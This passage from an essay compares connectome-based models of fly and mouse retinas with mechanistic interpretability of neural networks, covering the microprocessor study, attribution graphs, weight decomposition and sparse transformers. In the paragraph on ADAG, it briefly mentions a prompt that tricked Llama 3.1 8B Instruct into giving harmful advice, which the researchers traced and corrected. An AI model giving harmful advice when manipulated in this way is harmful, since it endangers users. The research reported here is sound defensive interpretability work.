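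The reversal came from Mi4 and Mi9, two types of cell that flank the T4 cell and inhibit it. In real flies, Mi4 responds to brightening and Mi9 to darkening. In the models with the wrong direction preference, these responses were swapped, so a bright edge triggered inhibition from the other side. All the models had the same connections and signs. A recording from T4c alone would be enough to rule out the wrong models, and the remaining ones predict the responses of Mi4 and Mi9 correctly. In a circuit that nobody had recorded from, a modeller would have to choose between the models by their small difference in error.

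Lappalainen and colleagues also tested the method on artificial networks whose connection strengths they knew. They built networks that recognised handwritten digits, then trained copies that had the same connections but were not given the original strengths. The median correlation between the activity of matching neurons in the original and the copy was 0.85 when a tenth of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when four-fifths did. Adding noisy estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. The test was easier than modelling a real circuit because the original and the copy obeyed the same equations, but it suggests that synapse counts are much more useful than a list of contacts when cells have many partners.

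Another approach is to interpret the wiring directly. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) worked out receptive fields for six types of fly cell from their connections and predicted that the cells encode the orientation of lines and edges. Seung made these predictions before anyone had tested the cells for that function.

### A retinal model fitted to glutamate signals

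Schröder, Klindt and colleagues (2020), in *System Identification with Biophysical Constraints*, fitted the connections in a model of the mouse's inner retina to recordings first and compared them with Helmstaedter and colleagues' map afterwards. The map supplied only the number of amacrine types, 45, and the idea that most pairs of types should not connect.

The model has 14 types of bipolar cell. Each filters the light over time, subtracts feedback from amacrine cells and converts the result into a probability of release. The amount of glutamate it releases is this probability multiplied by the number of vesicles ready at the synapse. A strong stimulus uses up the ready vesicles faster than the cell can replace them, so the response fades even if the light stays on. The model also has ten amacrine types that respond to both small and large stimuli, and 35 that respond only to large ones.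 Most of its 1,932 free parameters describe connections.

Schröder and colleagues fitted these to average glutamate signals from each bipolar type, recorded while a small spot or the whole field flickered at varying speeds and contrasts. They then tested the model on new recordings, including responses to natural films. For comparison, they also fitted a linear-nonlinear model, which is a simple filter followed by a fixed curve, and an LSTM, a general-purpose recurrent network with about as many parameters as their own model. The table gives the correlation between prediction and recording.

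| Model | Small spot (training) | Whole field (training) | Natural films (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Retinal circuit | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.24 |

The circuit model and a network with no biological structure predicted responses to the films equally well. Neither predicted them closely, although part of the error comes from noise in the test recordings, each an average of only five repetitions.

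The stronger evidence for the model comes from simulated drug experiments. When Schröder and colleagues switched off the ten local amacrine types in the model, the responses of On bipolar cells became more transient and Off cells dipped further below their resting release. Real bipolar cells had changed in the same way when experimenters blocked glycine, the transmitter most of these amacrine cells use. The team had not fitted the model to those experiments.

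In both the model and the 2013 map, On bipolar cells connect mainly with On amacrine cells, and Off with Off. The model produced this pattern from responses alone, and the match was better than chance. But the match is less informative than it seems, because On and Off cells branch at different depths and an anatomist could have predicted the pattern without tracing any contacts. The model's proportion of On cells among the local amacrine types was no closer to the map's than a random network's was.

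Another of the team's checks shows why a good fit is weak evidence for a particular wiring. When they replaced the model's fitted feedback connections with random ones and changed nothing else, it did badly on the training data but surprisingly well on some of the test data. Their scoring method made this result more likely, because it matched each recording with whichever model output resembled it most. Even so, almost any rough feedback seems to have been enough for some stimuli.

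### Adding the shape of the cell

More detailed models represent each neuron as a branching cell with ion channels along its dendrites, instead of as a single voltage. Such models used to be very hard to fit because they have so many parameters. *Jaxley* (Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the error, using a single backward pass through the simulation. For a network of 2,000 branching neurons with 3.2 million parameters, this took 144 seconds. Changing one parameter at a time and rerunning the simulation would have taken more than two years.

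They applied it to the transient Off alpha cell, a large mouse ganglion cell whose dendrites show separate local calcium signals. The photoreceptors and bipolar cells in the model are simple, but the ganglion cell has a detailed shape and six kinds of ion channel. The team used 15,000 pairs of checkerboard images and calcium recordings to fit 287 parameters for the bipolar synapses and 320 for the ganglion cell.

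On new images, the model's predictions correlated modestly with the recordings, averaging 0.25 and reaching 0.51 at the best site. But stimulating one distant branch in the model produced a calcium signal that stayed local, as it does in the real cell, even though the model had not been fitted directly to this behavior.

Deistler and colleagues then compared the model with a small artificial neural network, using less training data. The network fitted the training data better, but the biological model predicted new responses better when data were scarce. The cell's anatomy rules out many solutions that happen to fit a small sample, while a flexible network needs more examples to rule them out.

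Even with better fitting, more than one answer can match the data. Deistler and colleagues took the voltage at every branch of a simulated cortical neuron, far more than an experimenter can usually record, and looked for all the channel densities that could produce those voltages. The voltages tightly constrained some densities and barely constrained others. A complete map of synapses would not help with the poorly constrained ones, because channel densities are properties of the membrane, not the connections.

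### Accurate predictions without a map

A modeller who only wants to predict what the retina sends to the brain may not need a connectome. In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) recorded from salamander ganglion cells during 50 minutes of natural images. The images changed every second and jittered to imitate small eye movements. The researchers trained a three-layer artificial network to predict the cells' firing. The first two layers each contain eight "cell types" repeated across the visual field, and the third represents the recorded ganglion cells.

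The network predicted responses to new images almost as accurately as the cells' trial-to-trial variability allowed. It also reproduced several responses that physiologists had discovered with artificial stimuli, even though it was trained only on natural scenes. For instance, if one flash is missing from a regular series, some ganglion cells respond strongly when it should have come, and so did the network. Versions trained on random flicker did not respond this way.

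The network's inner layers also resembled real neurons. The team compared them with recordings from 43 bipolar and amacrine cells in other salamander retinas that they had not used in training. For each recorded cell, they found the most similar of the network's 16 types. These matches were about as close as the best matches between one recorded interneuron and another.

The result seriously challenges the idea that a model must start from the wiring to be informative about a circuit's interior. But the match between units and interneurons is looser than a wiring diagram would give, because nothing in the network identifies a unit as a particular cell type. Maheswaranathan and colleagues do not claim that its layers correspond directly to bipolar and amacrine cells. A retina has more than 50 types of interneuron, so one unit may stand in for several. The researchers found each match by searching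 the network after the interneuron had been recorded. When the fly model predicts how Mi4 responds, by contrast, an experimenter knows in advance which cell to record.

The network also can't reproduce the slower changes that follow a shift in light level or prolonged stimulation, because its memory extends back only 400 milliseconds.

### What wiring adds to accuracy

The wiring seems to add little to the accuracy of predictions for a cell that researchers have already recorded at length. Schröder and colleagues' circuit model only matched the LSTM on new stimuli, and Deistler and colleagues' biological model had a clear advantage only when data were scarce. The case for starting from the wiring is stronger for predicting the responses of cells that nobody has recorded, or for finding out which of several mechanisms produces a response.

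Neurons' responses alone often can't show which mechanism produces them. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, a model of mouse cortex, removing a constraint that had kept synapse strengths within a realistic range hardly changed the match with recorded firing rates (scores of 0.70 and 0.73). But it did change the rules by which the simulated neurons connected, and in one group of cells it reversed the tendency to excite neurons with similar preferences.

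Knowing the sign of each connection, meaning whether it excites or inhibits, can help a modeller a great deal even when its strength is unknown. *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits* (2021) reports tests on simulated circuits with known connection strengths, which the modellers tried to recover from inputs and outputs. A standard method that favours sparse connections succeeded only when it was given the signs. This agrees with the fly model, in which predictions about brightening and darkening depended on correct signs. For the retina, a list of which amacrine cells excite, which inhibit and which do both may therefore help a modeller as much as a more precise count of synapses.

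### Why the retina has no equivalent yet

Modellers have used mapped synapse positions to simulate single starburst cells and small groups of them, but by late 2026 nobody seems to have published a simulation of a whole retinal circuit based on a dense map. *Macular*, a recent simulation platform, models the retina as layers of bipolar, amacrine and ganglion cells with adjustable parameters.

*Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a review of retinal models, argues that even a full connectome would probably not be enough to build such a model from the bottom up, because too many parameters would remain unknown. It recommends following the fly model by combining the wiring with a task or another principle that the circuit should satisfy. It also suggests using gene activity to determine which ion channels each cell type has.

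The number of parameters should not be the main obstacle. In the fly model, about 14 per cent of the possible pairs of cell types connect. If the same were true of a retina with 130 types, a model of the same form would have roughly 2,700 free parameters, which current methods can easily fit.

Deciding what those parameters describe would be harder. Gap junctions, which Eyewire II does not show, need their own terms in the equation. Large amacrine cells may need many compartments each, and VG3 cells would need different signs for different targets. Sharing parameters also depends on a correct list of cell types, and that list is unfinished. Ströh and colleagues found that A17 amacrine cells, long treated as one type, fall into two groups that differ mainly in size, but they don't yet know whether the groups have different roles.

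The choice of training task is also less obvious for the mouse retina than for the fly. Lappalainen and colleagues studied fly pathways already known to detect motion, whereas the mouse retina sends signals to the brain through more than 40 types of ganglion cell. Training a model to estimate motion would reveal little about cells that do something else. A modeller could instead fit the model's outputs to recordings from every ganglion cell type, for which large datasets now exist, and use the model to predict the activity of the bipolar and amacrine cells.

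With such a model, a modeller could directly measure what the wiring contributes by training one version with the measured synapse counts and another with counts estimated only from how much the branches of each pair of types overlap in depth. Both would probably predict the ganglion cells' responses well, since they would be fitted to them. If the first version predicted the responses of amacrine cells better, including the effect of silencing a particular type, the detailed tracing would account for the improvement. If the two did equally well, the depth of the branches, which anatomists could measure long before dense maps, would have been enough.

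## What the retina suggests about artificial networks with known weights

Retinal modellers have to fit the quantities that a wiring map leaves out. The work is easier with artificial neural networks, where nothing is left out. These networks consist of simple units joined by numerical weights, which training adjusts until the network performs its task well. Anyone who has the weights has the complete wiring diagram, including the sign and strength of every connection. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability still find it hard to work out how trained networks produce their outputs. Missing measurements can't explain all of their difficulties, so neuroscientists would probably face some of the same ones even with a perfect map of the retina.

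### A microprocessor with every connection known

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, much as anatomists reconstruct a retina. The resulting wiring diagram was good enough to simulate the chip running video games, and Jonas and Kording treated three of these, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

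They first disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of 1,565 had no effect. Another 186 were each necessary for only one game. These belong to simple circuits, such as one that adds two numbers, that only one game needed while starting up, but an experimenter who knew nothing about chips might call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

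"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" compared how often each transistor in a simulated chip running video games switched on with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, as many visual neurons are. The tuned transistors it examined had no direct role in setting the pixel's brightness, and their tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

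"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" used an algorithm to sort a chip's transistors by their connections. In one region, the algorithm found groups with recognisable jobs, such as storing a value or inverting a signal. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not reveal how the chip carries out instructions. In the mouse retina, grouping type 5 bipolar cells by their connections did reveal real types.

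Jonas and Kording conclude that more data will not produce understanding if the methods of analysis stay the same. They do not conclude that wiring diagrams are useless, since their simulation depended on one.

### Is a chip a fair comparison?

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that chips differ from brains. A small team designed the 6502 over a few years, whereas brains evolved, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. But they argue that several of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it is small and free of noise, and an experimenter can read or change any part of it.

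A more important difference for the retina is that the 6502 is a general-purpose machine. It runs *Donkey Kong* or *Pitfall* depending on the program in memory, which is not in the transistor diagram. A retina has no separate program. Its function depends on its connections and the properties of its cells, and a trained network's function likewise depends on its weights. Language models are a partial exception, because the text a user types can set the task.

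Retinal experimenters can also test a narrower function than starting a game. Destroying starburst cells was informative because a moving bar tests little besides direction selectivity. Jonas and Kording similarly say that their lesions would have meant more if the chip had repeated a single operation. They add that someone who already knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. Briggman and colleagues had a similar advantage in 2011 because they already knew which cells to trace.

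### What an artificial network makes available

Chris Olah, in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), lists reasons why an interpretability researcher's job should be easier than a neuroscientist's. A researcher can record every unit's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and return to the same unit later. They can also easily delete a unit, fix its activity or change a single weight. Different laboratories can study the same network. Olah and his collaborators all know one unit of the image-recognition network InceptionV1 as a car detector, whereas no two laboratories can study the same living neuron for long.

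Many vision networks also reuse the same weights at every position in an image. By Olah's count, the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct units, few enough to study one by one, while the first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons. The retina repeats its cell types in a similar way, but the copies are not identical.

| What a researcher needs to know | Mouse retina | Artificial network |
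|---|---|---|
| Which units connect | Mapped in small blocks, with some errors | Known exactly |
| Sign of each connection | Inferred from transmitters and receptors | Known exactly |
| Strength of each connection | Estimated from contact area or synapse counts | Known exactly |
| Timing | Recorded or fitted | Set by the network's equations |
| Routes missing from the map | Gap junctions in most volumes, spreading transmitter | None |
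| Activity | Recorded in a sample of cells | Available for every unit and any input |
| Result of repeating an experiment | Varies with the animal and its adaptation to light | Identical |
| What the basic units are | Cells, or sometimes single dendrites | Disputed |

All the quantities that the retinal models lacked are available in an artificial network. Olah argues that researchers can, in principle, use them to read algorithms directly off the weights, though he says this is tricky.

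One reason is that a weight's importance depends on the inputs the network receives. Suppose a unit *B* takes the value 2*A* − 3*C*, or zero if that is negative. The weight from *A* is positive, so *A* seems to excite *B*. But if *C* equals 1 whenever *A* does, the total is −1 and *B* stays at zero. Deleting *A* would then not change *B*. The three units' weights don't show how often *A* and *C* are active together. To find out, the researcher has to run the network on realistic inputs, or trace both units back to the input and know what inputs to expect.

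### Choosing the units

An anatomist can start with cells as the units of analysis, because membranes mark their boundaries. The units of an artificial network are just as easy to tell apart, but many respond in several unrelated situations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. For example, two units can represent three concepts as three patterns of joint activity, but then neither unit stands for a single concept.

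Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that each seem to represent one thing. They usually find these by training a second network to describe the first one's activity with a few entries from a large dictionary. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that such dictionaries are not unique, and that separately trained ones can contain different features. They recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Retinal anatomists had a similar problem in deciding what counts as a cell type, but they could check their answers against mosaics and gene activity. Interpretability researchers have no independent check as strong.

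Real neurons may be easier to interpret than artificial units. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, point out that a neuron can't fire at a negative rate and that firing uses energy. In some networks without such limits, one could mix the activities of several units without changing the output, by adjusting the next set of weights to compensate. The limits rule out many of these mixtures, and models that include these limits predict the responses of single neurons in the brain.

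The cell is not always the right unit in the retina either. The 2011 wiring rule, for example, concerns single starburst dendrites.

### What a part is for

Even with the right units, a researcher can mistake what a part responds to for what it does. Hu and colleagues cite a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity in many brain areas, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. Language models also carry grammatical information that they do not need for their task.

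Deleting part of a network can test whether that part matters, but the result can mislead if other parts compensate. In language models, later components sometimes make up for the loss of an attention head, a component that moves information between words. Hanson and colleagues suspected similar compensation in direction-selective ganglion cells.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) uses Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study to argue that AI interpretability only maps correlations in systems that researchers do not understand. This claim is too broad, because activation patching, one of the methods it criticises, replaces activity inside the network and measures the effect on the output. But Jonas and Kording also intervened, by disabling transistors, and still got a misleading answer. To avoid this, Hu and colleagues suggest that before intervening, researchers state what operation they think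 the part performs and predict which later quantities should change and which should not.

### Tracing one answer at a time

Lindsey and colleagues did something close to this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement for part of the model, with 30 million features in place of its ordinary units. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the next word. They call the resulting diagram an attribution graph, and compare their tools to those neuroscientists use to map the brain's wiring.

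For example, the model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this one. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, but the features that favour naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the model does use Texas as an intermediate step.

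The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model does not fully reproduce the original model's activity, so each graph contains error terms that nobody can interpret. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given and do not explain how they arise.

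The researchers needed more than the weights to produce these attribution graphs. Each graph describes a single prompt and uses the activity recorded while the network processed it, and the researchers named the features by looking at passages of text that activate them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the connections between such features are noisy when calculated in general rather than for a particular prompt. An attribution graph is therefore closer to a recording of one response, with the active connections marked, than to a connectome.

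### Splitting the weights into parts

Other researchers divide up the weights instead of the activity. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, it makes sense to look for them there.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each table of weights *W* as a sum of simple pieces:

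*W* ≈ Σ*c* **u***c* **v***c*ᵀ

When activity **x** reaches the table, piece *c* measures how much of the pattern **v***c* is in **x** and adds that amount of the pattern **u***c* to the table's output. If **x** contains none of **v***c*, the piece adds nothing. The researchers trained the pieces to add up to the original weights, with the model needing only a few of them for any given word. It should be possible to remove the others, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the model's output.

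The model used about 10,000 pieces, with an average of 205 at each position in the text. With every piece included, its average prediction error was 2.72, almost the same as the original's 2.71. With only the pieces that the method marked as necessary, the error rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had performed that well after only 8 to 12 per cent of its training computation, so the pieces left out also helped its predictions.

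In one of the team's examples, a simple circuit seems to explain more than it does. After "The princess lost", the full model gives the word "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers found six pieces of the model that, on their own, raised this to 0.895. But when they restored the most damaging combination they could find of the pieces they had left out, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces were enough to produce "her" on their own, but the circuit omitted the pieces that suppress other words.

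A stricter search kept 150 pieces, and the worst combination then lowered the probability only to 0.443. The researchers traced the two main routes by hand but did not try to explain the rest. One of the main routes carries the information that a princess is female, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and favours a pronoun.

Bushnaq and colleagues also have some evidence that the number of pieces reflects the model and not just their method. When they allowed up to eight times as many pieces, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000. In two dictionary methods, by contrast, the number of features grew roughly in step with the size of the dictionary. This check is useful but weaker than a mosaic, because it shows only that the count is stable.

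This method also depends on real text. A second network learned from the model's activity which pieces are needed for each word. The team knew the sign of every weight but still needed data to find the sign of some interactions. Two pieces can jointly raise the attention from one word to another when their activities have the same sign, and lower it when the signs differ. The weights do not show which combination usually occurs. Unlike a retinal anatomist with an unidentified transmitter, the researchers could find out by running the model.

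### Training a network to have few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the wiring simpler from the start by training language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

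The team chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day explaining each by hand. In the circuit for quotation marks, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Forty-one connections link these components to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. With so few connections to check, the team was optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without examples of the task.

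They were less hopeful about a circuit that counts brackets. Its main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simplified account add another 1,217. They found every circuit by starting from examples of the task, so they did not show that the weights alone were sufficient for even the simplest one.

The bracket circuit did lead to a successful prediction. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The table shows the weakness of this method with invented numbers, assuming that the model closes two brackets when the average exceeds 0.15.

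| Text so far | Open brackets | Length | Average | Brackets the model closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One, correctly |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two, correctly |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One, wrongly |
| Simple list after a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two, wrongly |

Gao and colleagues produced both kinds of error in the full model. Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability. These results come close to the most demanding kind of explanation, which is predicting new behaviour from the circuit, although the researchers had used the model's activity to understand the circuit.

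The approach takes too much computation to apply directly to the most capable models, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of the same ability. Most individual weights in sparse models also remain unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted weights one at a time, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters. When they tested the rules on new text, the rules were reliable for 15 and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights sampled in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary ones.

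These rules come from how deletion affects text, and they describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) treats reading a network from its weights without running it as a separate problem, closer to reading a program than to observing a computation.

### An account that a person can use

A faithful description of a network may be too large for anyone to understand. Lindsey and colleagues found that even simple answers seem to require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", which they simplified by grouping features and leaving many out. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that even an exhaustive map of a model's features and their functions would not provide understanding, and cites the nematode worm, whose connectome has not explained its behaviour. The worm is a weak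 example, because its wiring diagram lacks the signs and strengths of many connections, which an artificial network's weights supply. The 150 pieces behind the word "her" are better evidence, because everything in that model was measured.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that the search for circuits assumes that a simpler algorithm can explain the network's behaviour and that a small part of the network carries it out. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform some tasks in ways that have no simple description. In the retina, by contrast, a single rule about the direction of starburst dendrites summarises most of their synapses on ganglion cells, because the same arrangement recurs from cell to cell. A language model's parts may not repeat so regularly.

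Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from a successful graph. Automation can reduce this labour. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a program to group the features by their effects and a language model to describe each group. When a prompt tricked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into giving harmful advice, they found the groups responsible and could change the model's behaviour by adjusting them. Even when a program labels every part, someone still has to decide which parts belong in the explanation.

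Researchers can also analyse only part of a network, as retinal anatomists do in selective tracing. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only the parts of a model that process chosen inputs and put the rest into a single catch-all component. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7 per cent of the computation the full decomposition had required. In a larger model, they removed or rewrote memorised passages with very little effect on other text. But the method can miss a mechanism that the chosen inputs never activate.
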